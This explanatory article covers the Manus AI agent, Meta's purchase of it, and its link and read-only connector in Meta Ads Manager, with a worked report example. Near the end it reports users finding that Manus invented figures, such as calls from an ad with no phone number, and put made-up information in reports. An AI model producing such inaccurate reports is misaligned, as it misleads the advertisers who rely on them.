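# Manus AI in Meta Ads Manager

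## What are Ads Manager and Manus, and how did Meta come to own Manus?

Manus is an AI agent, software in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or code. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus. Two months later, Meta added a link to the agent in Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to buy, run and measure ads on Meta's services. Meta offered the agent as help with reports and analysis. In April 2026, China ordered the companies to undo the purchase, and Manus became independent again in September.

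### How an advertiser uses Ads Manager

Advertisers work at three levels in Ads Manager. A campaign has a single objective and contains one or more ad sets. Each ad set has its own audience, schedule, bid and, usually, budget, and contains the ads, which are the pictures, video, text and links that people see. A shoe shop might run one sales campaign with an ad set for past customers and another for strangers, and put three different ads in each. Meta's *Overview* of its Marketing API, the interface that outside software uses to do the same work, recommends a separate ad set for each audience so that the advertiser can control what each audience costs and compare the results.

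An advertiser chooses the objective first because it changes who sees the ad. Shopify lists the six that Meta offers: sales, leads (the contact details of possible customers), engagement, app promotion, traffic and awareness. Meta shows an awareness ad to as many people as it can, and an engagement ad to the people most likely to interact with it. Each ad set also has a narrower optimisation goal. Meta's *Bidding overview* compares two app promotion campaigns in which the advertiser pays for impressions, meaning each time an ad appears on a screen. The advertiser can aim to spend about $10 for 1,000 daily unique views if the goal is reach, or $10 per install if the goal is installs.

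Meta then decides by auction which ad a given person sees. The ad with the highest total value wins. The advertising writer Jon Loomer (2025) breaks that value down into the bid, the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, and the quality of the ad. If only money counted, he points out, rich advertisers with terrible ads would dominate. Under this system, a lower bid can win. Suppose, leaving quality aside, that one shop bids $20 for a sale and Meta puts the chance that this person will buy at 1 in 1,000. A second shop bids $10, but its chance is 3 in 1,000. Showing the first ad is worth 2 cents and showing the second is worth 3, so the second shop gets the space. Few advertisers now need to enter a bid, because Meta sets bids automatically. An advertiser who wants more control can add a limit or a target cost per result.

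Once the ads are running, Ads Manager reports what they cost and what came of them. An advertiser can look at spending, impressions, clicks and results for a whole campaign or a single ad, and split the figures by age, gender, country, device or platform. Three terms matter for everything that follows:

- Cost per click (CPC) is spending divided by the number of clicks.
- Return on ad spend (ROAS) is the revenue credited to the ads divided by what they cost, so $500 of advertising with $2,000 of credited sales has a ROAS of 4.
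- Attribution is the set of rules by which Meta credits a sale to an ad.

Attribution is the hardest of these terms to interpret. Under the default rule in Meta's *Ad Campaign Group Insights*, a sale counts if the buyer clicked the ad in the previous seven days or saw it in the previous day. If someone scrolled past the shoe shop's ad on Monday and bought shoes on Tuesday, the ad gets credit for the sale, even if they had already meant to buy the shoes. A longer window can raise ROAS without any extra sales.

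Meta also changed which clicks it counts when crediting sales to ads, during the months when advertisers were trying out Manus. For years it had counted shares, saves and likes as clicks, while outside measurement tools generally counted only clicks on links. On 3 March 2026, Meta announced that it too would count only link clicks, starting later that month with campaigns aimed at website or in-store sales. PPC Land (2026) reported that billing stayed the same. In *Click-Through Attribution Now Requires a Link Click*, Loomer admits misunderstanding the old rule. For the affected campaigns, click-credited sales from February and April 2026 measure different things, so any person or software comparing the two months needs to take the change into account.

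### What Meta had already automated

Long before Manus, Meta had taken over many of the choices described above. Advantage+ is its name for automated settings and campaign types that choose audience, placement, budget and creative. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country, and images, video and text, and Meta's systems decide who sees which version, where, and at what price.

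*Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App* (Mahon, 2025), a post on Meta's developer blog, describes the three settings that define an Advantage+ campaign. Advantage+ campaign budget moves money between ad sets to get the best results. Advantage+ audience combines what the advertiser knows about its customers with Meta's own predictions. Advantage+ placements looks for the cheapest effective spots across Meta's services. All three must be on, and if an advertiser excludes even one placement, the whole campaign loses its Advantage+ status. The audience setting also treats most of what an advertiser enters as suggestions. According to Rijo, location and minimum age are the main firm limits left.

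Rijo traces the suite to Apple's restrictions on tracking iPhone users across apps, which began in April 2021 and removed most of the identifiers Meta had used to follow a person from an ad to a purchase. Meta turned to statistical modelling to fill the gap, which no single advertiser had the data or computing power to do alone. Meta launched the Advantage brand in March 2022 and automated shopping campaigns that August, citing 15 of its own tests in which purchases cost 12% less than in advertisers' usual campaigns. In May 2025 it began to merge automated and manual campaign setup, so that a campaign's settings determine whether it counts as Advantage+.

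This automation covered only the delivery of ads. Advertising teams still had to read the reports, work out why, for example, the cost of a sale had doubled, and explain it to a client or a boss. They did this by hand or wrote their own programs using the Marketing API. An AI agent seemed well suited to this work.

### Agents, chatbots and Manus

A chatbot replies to a message, while an agent works through a task in a loop. According to a post by Manus's engineers that Lan's Log reproduces, the model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action until the task is complete. If asked which of ten suppliers is cheapest, a plain chatbot answers from what it learned in training, while an agent can open ten websites, copy the prices into a spreadsheet and hand over the file. Now that chatbots also have web search and code tools, the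 difference is largely in how many steps the software takes before a person checks the work.

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in China in 2022. Its first success was Monica, a 2023 browser extension that offered several companies' language models in one interface for translating, summarising and writing. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly offered about $30 million for the company in 2024, but Xiao turned it down. Butterfly Effect began work on Manus that October. Ji Yichao, a co-founder of the product, became chief scientist, and Zhang Tao ran product development.

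Manus opened to invited users on 6 March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it could screen résumés, plan trips and analyse stocks, and Ji called it "truly autonomous", unlike agents that need some supervision. United Nations University wrote of a potential shift from AI as an assistant to AI as an "independent digital proxy". People resold invitations for more than $1,000.

The language models inside Manus came from other companies. 吕 (2026), in *Manus 2.0独立回归，直面大厂Agent竞争*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, names Anthropic as one of the suppliers. Butterfly Effect built the tools, the virtual computers on which tasks ran, and the system that managed what the model read at each step. Because the American models were not available in China, the company built Manus for customers elsewhere.

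In April 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, valuing it at roughly $500 million. The US Treasury began to examine the investment under new rules on American money in Chinese AI. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rules did not apply, partly because Manus trained no foundation models and partly because Butterfly Effect was registered in the Cayman Islands.

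In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters from Beijing and Wuhan to Singapore, taking about 40 of its roughly 120 China-based staff and laying off the rest. It also blocked users in mainland China and shelved a Chinese version it had planned with Alibaba. The original Beijing company, however, remained registered in China.

Manus earned revenue from subscriptions, which cost $19 to $199 a month according to the research firm Sacra. On 17 December 2025, Manus announced that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after launch, and claimed that no startup had reached that figure faster. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of subscription income projected over a year, so a company growing by more than 20% a month, as Manus said it was, has collected much less than that in cash. Including usage fees and other income, the annual rate was $125 million,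 and the company had 105 people.

### The sale to Meta

Meta announced the purchase twelve days later, on 29 December, without disclosing the price. The Wall Street Journal put it at more than $2 billion, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), and 吕 gives a range of $2 billion to $3 billion. The bottom of that range is 16 times the yearly revenue rate that Manus had just published, and about the valuation at which Manus had been trying to raise money when Meta approached.

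In its announcement, much of which Fierce Network reprinted, Meta said it would keep operating and selling Manus as a service, which it planned to bring to "many more businesses". It would also build the agent into its own consumer and business products, including its assistant, Meta AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Manus's staff of about 100 would join Meta's AI organisation, and Xiao became a vice president at Meta. Because Manus's early backers included China's Tencent, a Meta spokesperson added that no Chinese ownership would continue after the deal and that Manus would end its services and operations in China.

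In its own announcement, Manus promised to keep selling subscriptions through its app and website and to stay in Singapore, and called avoiding disruption for customers its "top priority". Xiao said the company would gain a stronger foundation "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made". Manus did not mention advertising in the announcement, but said it hoped to eventually extend the subscription to the millions of businesses on Meta's platforms.

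Meta also said that Manus had processed more than 147 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and had created more than 80 million virtual computers. Both figures came from Manus, which had published them in its post of 17 December. PPC Land (2026) took them as a sign of "meaningful deployment at scale". That is fair if scale means the amount of computing, but the figures are a poor guide to how many people used Manus or how well it did their tasks.

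The 147 trillion tokens include repeated text, because an agent re-reads its whole record of a task at every step. If a task starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000 more, the record is 52,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has read about 1.3 million. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Manus put its average at around 100 tokens read for every token written. If that ratio held throughout, and if the total covers both kinds, the models wrote only about 1.5 trillion of the 147 trillion tokens. The cost also depends on how much of the text the system had stored from earlier steps. The same post gives the price of reading a million tokens with one of Anthropic's models as $3, or 30 cents if the text is stored. At those rates, reading 147 trillion tokens could cost anywhere from $44 million to $441 million.

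The company explained in *Introducing Wide Research* that every Manus session runs on its own cloud machine, so 80 million virtual computers means roughly 80 million sessions. A person who gave Manus a new task every working day would account for about 200 sessions in a year. Dividing the total number of tokens by the number of machines gives an average of about 1.8 million tokens per machine, which is more consistent with long, multi-step tasks than with quick questions.

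Neither company said how many people paid for Manus. At $19 a month, the lowest price Sacra lists, subscription income of $100 million a year would mean roughly 440,000 subscribers at most, and fewer if some chose more expensive plans. Meta referred to "millions of users and businesses" in its announcement, so unless discounts were very deep, most of them were using Manus for free.

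## What did advertisers get in February 2026?

In February 2026, Meta added a link to Manus to the Tools menu of Ads Manager and began promoting the agent inside the product. The link opened Manus's own website, where advertisers needed a Manus account. By the end of the month, some advertisers could also connect their advertising data to Manus, but only on Manus's site. Meta is not known to have announced any of this at the time, so this account relies on screenshots, trade press reports and advertisers' own tests.

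### The rollout by date

Meta came closest to giving advance notice on 28 January, in its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, did not mention Manus in their prepared remarks, but Zuckerberg brought it up near the end of a long answer about future revenue, which he had warned would contain little detail. He said many businesses already paid for Manus, and that "integrating that kind of thing into our ads and business manager" would be powerful for the millions of others that rely on Meta. He did not give a date or describe a product.

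The earliest known sighting came 13 days later, in a 10 February screenshot of Manus in the Ads Manager menu. PPC Land traced it to oncescuradu, a user of Meta's social network Threads. The app researcher Ahmed Ghanem also posted a screenshot on Threads, showing a pop-up that promoted the agent. Social Media Today reported on Ghanem's post and added that all Meta advertisers could now find Manus in the Tools menu. On 17 February, Adegbola's *Meta adds Manus AI tools into Ads Manager* reported the same on the trade site Search Engine Land. The next day, Loomer (2026) published a test of the link.

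On 21 February, PPC Land reported that the link was in the "Manage" group of the Tools menu, between Instant Forms, which collect leads, and Media Library, which holds an advertiser's pictures and videos. It also reported that Meta had added the link that week, but oncescuradu's screenshot was already 11 days old. Meta may have moved the link after the screenshot was taken, or the link may have been in the same place all along.

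None of these reports cites a statement from Meta about the change. In early March, Digiday's *WTF is Meta's Manus tool?* said Meta had added the agent "quietly". Later that month, Jon Loomer Digital's *AI-Related Ad Account Shutdowns, Meta AI Chat, and More* reported that Meta had now "formally announced" ways to connect Manus to its business tools. Trade writers who explained in February what Meta intended by the link were therefore interpreting a menu item and a few notices.

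### A link for everyone, pop-ups for some

The Tools entry was a fixed menu item that advertisers had to look for. The pop-ups appeared unprompted while people worked in Ads Manager, and only some advertisers saw them. Social Media Today and Adegbola both called the pop-ups "in-stream", which in advertising usually refers to ads shown during a video but here meant only that they appeared while an advertiser was working. Nobody outside Meta seems to know how many advertisers saw a pop-up or how Meta chose them.

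Every advertiser may have had the Tools entry, but the claim is thinly sourced. MediaPost's *Meta Integrates Manus AI In Ads Manager* repeats it and credits Social Media Today with spotting Ghanem's screenshot, while PPC Land relied on Search Engine Land. Four outlets made the claim, but perhaps only one or two of their journalists had checked an account. First-hand sightings are better evidence, and there are enough to show that the entry was widespread. Loomer had the link by 18 February, Graphed's *Manus AI in Facebook Ads Manager* (2026) reports a sighting in mid-February, and Propellernet's *Manus AI and the Next Evolution of Meta Advertising* reports that the agency also found it in the menu.

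Graphed, which sells a competing data analysis product, also lists restrictions that would have shut out many advertisers. It says Manus worked only with sales campaigns and certain conversion settings, and that Meta excluded political campaigns and advertisers of housing, jobs and credit. The Keyword's *Manus AI testing shows mixed results in Meta Ads Manager* repeated the list. Graphed gives no source for these limits, and they make little sense for a link to another website. Graphed may have confused Manus with Business AI, a separate Meta feature that answers shoppers' questions about an advertised product. The limits look more like the conditions for that feature, which Jon Loomer Digital described as available only in sales campaigns with website-related settings.

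Meta worded its notices broadly. The Keyword's *Meta Integrates $2bn Manus Agent Into Ads Manager* quotes the pop-up, which called Manus "your new AI work partner" and said it could automate tasks such as analysing data and generating reports. The article says Meta also mentioned research and recurring tasks. Loomer saw a banner on the Account Overview page with the words "Automate your workflows with Manus AI" and a button marked "Try it now". Someone reading these notices beside their own campaign figures would naturally assume that Manus would analyse their own data.

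### Where the link led

Jon Loomer Digital's *Manus AI Ads Manager Integration (Plus 7 Updates)* gives the fullest account of what happened after an advertiser clicked "Try it now". The button took Loomer to Manus's own website. He had also seen a version of the page with example prompts, and he tried "Instagram Ads Generator", which was built around a pottery course. When he submitted the prompt, he had to log in. After logging in, he learned that Manus was a paid product with a seven-day trial.

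He found nothing that connected the agent to his advertising account and concluded that there was "no integration at this point". He wrote that the whole thing felt "slapped together" and that the mention of Manus was little more than an ad for another Meta product. But other people had reported a real integration, and he acknowledged that his account might not have it yet or that those reports might describe something Meta had not released.

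The address behind the Tools entry fits his account. PPC Land recorded that it led to a Meta-related page on Manus's website and included tracking parameters, which are short labels at the end of a web address that let a site's owner see where a visitor came from. Manus could use them to count how many people arrived from Ads Manager and how many of those subscribed. Companies routinely put such labels on links in ads and newsletters, and the labels do not give the site access to a visitor's campaigns or spending.

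On the landing page, as it stood in April, Manus suggested six tasks:

- generating Instagram ads
- turning a Facebook page into a website
- planning 30 days of posts
- studying what competitors publish
- finding creators who suit a brand
- improving product photos

All six prompts involve making marketing material or researching the market. None involves reading an advertiser's campaign results, although Meta used data analysis and reports as its examples in the pop-up. The page had probably changed little since February, because both prompts Loomer named, for Instagram ads and product images, are on the list.

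Suppose a shoe shop owner wanted to know why her cost per sale had doubled, and clicked the pop-up on 18 February. If she got what Loomer got, she reached a general-purpose agent that had no information about her campaigns. To get an answer, she would presumably have had to export the figures from Ads Manager and upload the file to Manus herself, which she could already have done before Meta bought the company.

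### Was it free?

Bowling (2026), in *Meta Puts AI Agents in Ads Manager*, told business owners that Meta was including the agent "at no additional cost for all advertisers". That claim was doubtful from the start, because Loomer had run into a subscription offer on 18 February. But a week later, in Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta No Longer Prioritizes Suggestions (Plus Manus AI and 4 Updates)*, he reported that a paid plan no longer seemed necessary. He could use a lighter version of the agent, Manus 1.6 Lite, with a limited number of credits, the units Manus uses to meter its work.

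Advertisers could therefore probably try Manus for free by 6 March, when Bowling's post appeared. This does not mean that Meta included the full product with Ads Manager. Loomer mentioned no special allowance for advertisers, and Manus was still selling subscriptions.

### A link or an integration?

Many writers described something much closer to a built-in feature. Adegbola wrote that Meta was "embedding" the agent "directly into Ads Manager". *Meta Integrates Manus AI Tools Directly Into Ads Manager* (2026), a blog post by the agency Wildnet Technologies, went further and claimed that advertisers no longer needed to export data for deep analysis or switch between dashboards. Digiday quoted Tim Vanderhook, chief executive of the advertising technology company Viant, warning that "autonomous media buying is no longer theoretical".

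The Keyword quoted Alexander Zakharov predicting that Manus would adjust bids and targeting without a human approving each step. A version of the article that includes later details says Manus does not change ads. Nobody who tested the agent in February is known to have seen it change a bid.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "integration". It can mean that a tool runs inside Ads Manager, as Meta's own reporting screens do, or that a tool on another website has permission to read an advertising account. Outside reporting software has long had that kind of access through the Marketing API.

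There is very little evidence that Manus ran inside Ads Manager. PPC Land wrote that Meta was embedding the agent in advertisers' workflow, but the same article recorded a link to an outside site. Graphed reported that some advertisers had a "deeper integration with in-stream prompts" while others got only the redirect, but those prompts were apparently the pop-ups, which only recommended Manus. The Keyword wrote that Manus answered questions "inside the interface" and that only some accounts sent users elsewhere, but its article summarised Graphed's findings and was not a separate test.

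The evidence that Manus could read account data is much stronger, at least for the last week of February. When Loomer tried again, the Tools entry still took him out of Ads Manager, but on Manus's site he found a button for connecting other tools, with Meta Ads Manager at the top of the list. He connected it and selected his ad accounts, and Manus summarized what it could do with them. Loomer could not tell whether the option was new or he had missed it the first time.

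Other advertisers may have had access a few days before him. On 21 February, PPC Land reported, John Goldman complained on X that Manus gave wrong answers and said he had been running it on Ads Manager for "the last couple days". He was replying to Austen Allred, the founder of an AI training platform, who had struggled with advertising APIs for six months and welcomed Manus as a "much better agent for Meta ads". In the comments PPC Land quoted, neither man explained how Manus got the data. Manus can operate a web browser, so it could have read the figures off the screen, or either man could have uploaded exported files.

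Chris Rigas, vice president of media at the agency Markacy, told Digiday in early March that Manus had access to Ads Manager through an API and could compile performance reports faster than similar AI tools. He said it provided access "in a turnkey way that I haven't had before". Propellernet also tested a beta version of the connection, which it reached through Manus's list of connectors.

Loomer's first account therefore best describes the Tools entry, which was a promotional link to a separate product. His conclusion that there was no integration at all was either too broad or out of date within a week. Accounts probably differed for a while. If Meta and Manus were switching on the data connection in stages, one advertiser could have found only a subscription offer while another was already asking questions about live campaigns. They did release it in stages in March. Manus officially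 introduced the connector on 18 March as an "early beta" and warned that it might not yet be available to everyone.

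## How did Manus read an ad account and produce a report?

When an advertiser asked about a campaign, Manus split the question into steps, fetched the figures, ran the calculations as code and turned the result into a file such as a slide deck. It did this on a computer in the cloud, outside Ads Manager. Manus could get the figures from an uploaded file, through a web browser logged in to the advertiser's account or, with the connector of 18 March, directly from Meta's Marketing API. The connector could read campaigns but not change them.

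### From a question to a finished file

Ji Yichao, Manus's chief scientist, explained the agent's design in a July 2025 company post. At an earlier startup, he had trained his own language models, which became irrelevant when GPT-3 came out. At Manus, he used other companies' models and concentrated on what he called context engineering, which means controlling the input the model uses to choose each step. By the time of the post, his team had rebuilt the agent's framework four times, largely by trial and error.

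Each action in the agent's loop is a tool call, a short written instruction for other software to do something such as open a web page, run a program or save a file. According to Ji, the average task takes around 50 calls. As the record of the task grows, the model can stray from the user's request.

Manus deals with this by writing a plan. On complex tasks, it tends to create a file named todo.md that lists the steps, then rewrite the file as it works, ticking off completed items. Ji's reason for the list was that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text, and each rewrite puts a fresh copy of the plan at the end. For an advertising report, the list might begin with finding the right campaigns and end with checking the slides.

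Manus also uses files as the agent's memory. Models of the time could read 128,000 tokens or more at once, but Ji found that this was often too little, that models got worse well before the limit, and that long inputs were expensive. Manus therefore saves bulky material to a file and keeps only the file's location in the record, so that the agent can reopen it later. Advertising data can easily reach that size. Daily figures for 200 ads over a year fill 73,000 rows, which a program is better suited to add up than a language model is to read.

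Manus keeps failed steps in its record. If Meta's system rejects a request because the dates are in the wrong format, for example, the error message stays where the model can read it. Ji found that this makes the model less likely to repeat the mistake, although some developers would delete the failed attempt before trying again. Keeping the record helps only when a failure is visible. A program that adds up the wrong column produces no error message, which is one way mistakes can get into a finished report.

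Ji described two other weaknesses that matter for advertising work. First, an agent with more tools is more likely to pick the wrong one, so each service a user connects adds to that risk. To reduce it, Manus blocks groups of tools at steps where they make no sense. Second, when Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, a job much like reviewing 20 ads, it often repeated similar actions because the record was full of them, and this sometimes led it to make things up. Manus adds small variations in wording and format to break the pattern.

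Descriptions of the design differ on whether one agent did all of this. Tizkova's *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers* describes a planner agent that splits the request into subtasks and executor agents that carry them out. E2B supplies the cloud computers, so it had reason to know, but Ji's post describes a single loop that keeps its own list. The two may describe different versions. By December 2025, Manus had moved beyond the design in Ji's post, and Ji had given a webinar on the changes, including how several agents coordinate. Advertisers who connected their accounts in March 2026 probably used something closer to the later design, though the basic cycle of planning, acting and reading the result would have been similar.

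### The virtual computer

Manus starts a separate cloud machine for each task, which the company calls a sandbox. The sandbox has an internet connection, a browser, file storage and ordinary software, and the agent can install programs or write its own. The agent has full control of the sandbox and could wipe its disk, but this would not affect other tasks or the user's Manus account, because the sandbox has no access to them. Manus would then replace the sandbox. Several tasks can run at once, and the user's computer does not need to be on.

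The main benefit for an advertiser is that a program's arithmetic can be checked. Anyone who doubts a figure in the report can open the task's file list, or ask Manus for the code, and see which columns the program used. But Manus may delete a machine after 7 days of inactivity on a free account or 21 days on the Pro plan. If the user later reopens the task, Manus restores the finished files and the user's uploads, but not the intermediate code. An advertiser who questions a report two months later may therefore have the slides but no record of how Manus calculated the numbers.

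The machine can also hold the access keys the agent needs to use other services, so it matters who else can get in. A person with a shared link to a task sees only the conversation and the finished files, but a collaborator can give the agent instructions and, through it, open or change anything on the machine. Manus turns off all connectors when collaboration begins. If an advertising agency invited a client to collaborate on a task, the live link to the ad account would therefore stop working there, but the client could still reach any campaign data the agent had saved as a file.

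### Uploading an export

The simplest way to give Manus campaign data was to export a table from Ads Manager and attach it to the request. This needed no permission from Meta and carried no risk to the campaigns, because Manus saw only the exported figures and had no access to the account.

However, the agent could work only with what was in the file. If the advertiser left out the revenue column, Manus could not calculate ROAS, and if the table had one row per campaign, it could not identify which ad had done badly. The advertiser had to know which figures would answer a question before asking it. Each new question could require another export, a chore Manus was supposed to remove.

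An export also goes out of date. Meta can credit a sale to an ad up to seven days after a click, so a table exported on Monday may understate what the weekend's ads earned. Databricks, a data company with its own connector for Meta ads, warns users that figures for recent dates may be incomplete until that period ends. A live connection has the same problem on Monday, but by the following week the agent could fetch the corrected figures itself.

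### Using a browser

Manus could also operate two kinds of web browser. The first ran on the virtual computer. According to Manus' *Introducing Cloud Browser*, the user logs in to a website by hand, and Manus does not record what the user types. If the user consents, Manus then encrypts and saves the cookies, small files that let a website recognise someone who has already logged in. Later tasks can use the same login until it expires or the user deletes it. Manus warns that some websites may treat the browser as automated and ask for extra security checks, because it connects from a data centre.

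The other kind avoids those checks by working in the user's own browser. In November 2025, Manus introduced Browser Operator, an extension for Chrome and Edge that works on websites where the user is already logged in. The user approves each task, and Manus opens a new tab for it. The user can watch, take over by clicking in the tab, or stop the task by closing the tab. Manus opened the extension to all users on 22 November, but cautioned that dragging items and filling in multi-step forms might not work well.

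It is unclear how many advertisers used either browser to read Ads Manager. Graphed wrote that Manus was working from the Ads Manager "interface or API" in February, but did not explain how it knew. Manus's examples for Browser Operator were research databases, search marketing tools and customer records. Its *Introducing Preferred Browser*, from May 2026, came closest to advertising when it mentioned checking an analytics dashboard. The design did not rule out using Ads Manager, but the agent would have had to set the dates and find the right columns on screen, as a person does.

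The browser also let the agent do much more than an export or the connector did. If an advertiser can raise a budget in Ads Manager, software operating their logged-in browser can too. The cloud browser is supposed to ask the user before any major action, such as placing an order or sending an email, but unlike a read-only permission, this safeguard works only if the agent recognises that an action is major. Manus says that Browser Operator logs everything it does, but users can find a mistake in the log only after it has happened.

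### The connector

To set up the connector, the user opened the Connectors tab on Manus's site, chose Meta Ads Manager, clicked "Connect" and approved read-only access. Manus told users to start a new session after that and ask questions about their ads. The user could connect several ad accounts and switch between them, which would suit an agency with many clients. Manus did not say whether one report could combine figures from more than one account.

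Manus said that the connection went through Meta's "official API". Meta requires outside software to request each permission by name, and the user can grant some and refuse others. The ads_read permission lets software fetch advertising reports, while ads_management also lets it create campaigns and manage ads. Manus did not say which one it requested, but its description of the connection fits ads_read.

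The choice matters because it determines which company enforces the limit. If Manus had only ads_read, Meta would refuse any attempt to change a budget, even if the agent had somehow been led to try. If Manus had the broader permission and simply gave the agent no tools for editing, the advertiser would be relying on Manus's software. (Despite its name, ads_read also lets software send Meta reports of events on an advertiser's website, but Manus did not offer this as a feature.)

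In either case, Manus stated that the connector "cannot make changes to your campaigns". Manus could suggest pausing an ad or raising a budget, but a person had to make the change in Ads Manager. Meta (2026) later introduced a connector that lets other companies' agents create, edit and delete campaigns.

Meta's *Ads Insights API*, the documentation for the Marketing API's reporting features, describes what such a connection can fetch. A request names an account, campaign, ad set or ad, and can also specify a period, metrics and how to split them. One of Meta's examples requests a campaign's clicks over the last seven days, split by gender. The reply shows 7,346 clicks from women, 3,788 from men and 79 from people of unknown gender. Nearly any metric in Ads Manager is available this way.

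Meta's servers had therefore already done much of the counting. The agent had to turn an ordinary question into the right request, which is harder than it looks. Someone who asks how many people clicked an ad may want the number of clicks or the number of different people who clicked, which Meta reports separately.

Manus presented the connector as an analyst that anyone on a team could question. The suggested prompts ranged from simple lookups, such as which age group clicked most often, to requests for the three best ways to improve an account. One was to have Manus find the image with the best conversion rate and make 30 new ads based on it. The Keyword also described a feature named Meta Ads Analyzer, which looked for ad delivery problems and the causes of rising costs.

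Manus could deliver the answer as text, slides, an infographic, a dashboard or a website, and connectors for Google's office software and the automation service Zapier could pass it on to other programs. Users could also schedule daily or weekly summaries. Manus released a new version of its scheduling feature on 18 May, two months after the connector. The company promised analysis "in seconds", which is plausible for a single total, but a slide deck that needs dozens of tool calls would take longer.

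Manus also claimed that it encrypted users' data and would "never store your raw performance metrics", but it did not define "raw" or "store". The claim cannot mean that no figures stayed on its systems, because Manus keeps finished slides, and these can include metrics such as a campaign's ROAS. The agent may also have saved Meta's replies to files while it worked, since Ji's design relied on files as memory. Manus most likely meant that it kept no permanent copy of the ad account and requested the figures from Meta each time, which would fit its promise to query accounts "in real-time".

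Manus probably passed the figures on to other companies' language models. A model has to read a campaign's results to comment on them, and Manus named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its model suppliers. Manus said it did not use customers' data to train models.

### The other connections announced with it

Manus released two more connectors on the same day, and Meta's announcement also covered WhatsApp. With the Instagram connector, Manus could read figures such as views, likes and saves, but unlike with the ads connector, it could also publish posts, carousels, stories and reels from a business or creator account. The connector for Instagram Creator Marketplace, where brands look for people to promote their products, let Manus search more than two million creators in 18 countries. Businesses in the European Union could not use it, although the 18 countries included France, Germany, Spain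 and the Netherlands. Manus also described this connector's access as read-only, yet one of its suggested prompts was for creating an invitation-only campaign with a fixed offer, which seems to require more than reading. In WhatsApp Business, users could send Manus text, voice messages, images, PDFs and data files, and receive finished reports in the chat. Social Media Today reported that Meta promised "professional-grade results" from it. Personal WhatsApp accounts did not qualify.

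Both connectors were also early betas. Manus opened the Instagram publishing connector to every user from the start but released the Ads Manager connector gradually.

### One request from start to finish

Manus' *What Can I Do with the Meta Ads Manager Connector?* suggests asking for a slide deck that compares the ROAS and CPC of two campaigns, "Summer Sale" and "Winter Promo". Suppose a shoe shop makes this request in late March 2026. The campaign figures and dates below are invented, and the steps are reconstructed from Meta's documentation and Ji's account of the agent.

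Summer Sale ran in July 2025 and Winter Promo in December 2025. Manus starts with a plan: find the two campaigns, fetch their figures, calculate the ratios, build the slides and check them. It then needs the following data for each campaign:

- the campaign's name (campaign_name in Meta's system)
- the amount spent (spend)
- the number of clicks (clicks)
- the value of the purchases credited to the ads
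- the first and last dates that the figures cover (date_start and date_stop)
- the rule used to credit sales (attribution_setting)

Calculating the first two ratios requires only spending, clicks and purchase value. A reader can use the dates and the attribution rule to judge whether the comparison is fair.

Manus can ask for both campaigns in one request to the ad account, with a row for each campaign. The shop did not mention any dates, however, and Meta's default period is the last 30 days. Neither campaign was running then, so the reply contains no results. A careless agent might report that the campaigns had spent nothing. A better one takes the empty reply as a sign that the period is wrong, and tries again with 1 July to 31 December 2025. This time it gets two rows. It saves them and runs a short program:

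- Summer Sale's CPC is $2,000 ÷ 1,600 clicks = $1.25, and its ROAS is $7,000 ÷ $2,000 = 3.5.
- Winter Promo's CPC is $500 ÷ 250 clicks = $2.00, and its ROAS is $3,000 ÷ $500 = 6.0.

The main slide could then contain this table:

| Campaign (invented figures) | Spend | Clicks | Credited revenue | CPC | ROAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Sale | $2,000 | 1,600 | $7,000 | $1.25 | 3.5 |
| Winter Promo | $500 | 250 | $3,000 | $2.00 | 6.0 |
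| Both | $2,500 | 1,850 | $10,000 | $1.35 | 4.0 |

The ROAS in the bottom row has to be calculated from the totals. Averaging the two campaigns' ROAS figures would give 4.75, which is too high because a simple average gives the small campaign as much weight as the large one.

Manus can check the CPC it calculates against the one Meta supplies. But Meta's standard CPC covers all clicks, including likes and shares. If only 1,000 of Summer Sale's 1,600 clicks were on the link to the shop, each visit to the shop cost $2.00, not $1.25. A good slide would show which clicks are included in the CPC.

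Winter Promo's clicks cost 1.6 times as much as Summer Sale's, but it still had the better return because each click brought in about 2.7 times as much credited revenue. Winter Promo earned $12.00 per click, compared with about $4.38 for Summer Sale.

A useful report would put this into a sentence or two, next to the dates and the attribution rule. It might also give each campaign's revenue minus its ad spending, which was $5,000 for Summer Sale and $2,500 for Winter Promo before the cost of the shoes. The 6.0 describes only the $500 that the shop spent in December, so it doesn't show what would happen if the owner moved the summer budget to the winter campaign. The two rows don't show whether the next $2,000 would reach people who are less interested in shoes.

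## How far could its answers be trusted, and what were the risks?

Manus was probably dependable for looking up a single figure and less so for comparing campaigns. It was weakest at judging whether the ads had caused the sales, which nobody can determine from account data alone. No controlled test of Manus on advertising data seems to exist, so this assessment is based on a few users' reports and on tests of similar agents. Read-only access kept the connector from changing campaigns, but it did not prevent bad advice or leaks.

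### What users found

The warmest early review was Austen Allred's post on X, which had 13,300 views according to PPC Land. He praised the convenience of no longer having to deal with advertising APIs himself, but did not say whether he had checked any answers. Someone replied that Manus "doesn't do anything more than you can get through the API". That was probably true of the figures, since Meta supplied them either way. But for someone like another person in the thread, who had recently been cursing the API documentation at two in the morning, most of the benefit is not having to write the code.

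John Goldman complained that Manus had reported calls to his business from an ad that contained no phone number. His reply, as PPC Land quotes it, breaks off at the words "And it suggests we optimize". Graphed wrote that Manus had recommended optimising for those calls, which is a reasonable guess but goes further than Goldman's quoted words. He is not known to have published Manus's report, so it is unclear whether Manus misread a column or invented the calls.

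Chris Rigas of the agency Markacy liked how quickly Manus compiled reports, but told Digiday that its outputs often contained made-up information in the agency's tests. He was not yet sending any of them on. A fast first draft saves time even if someone has to check it, though how much depends on how long the checking takes.

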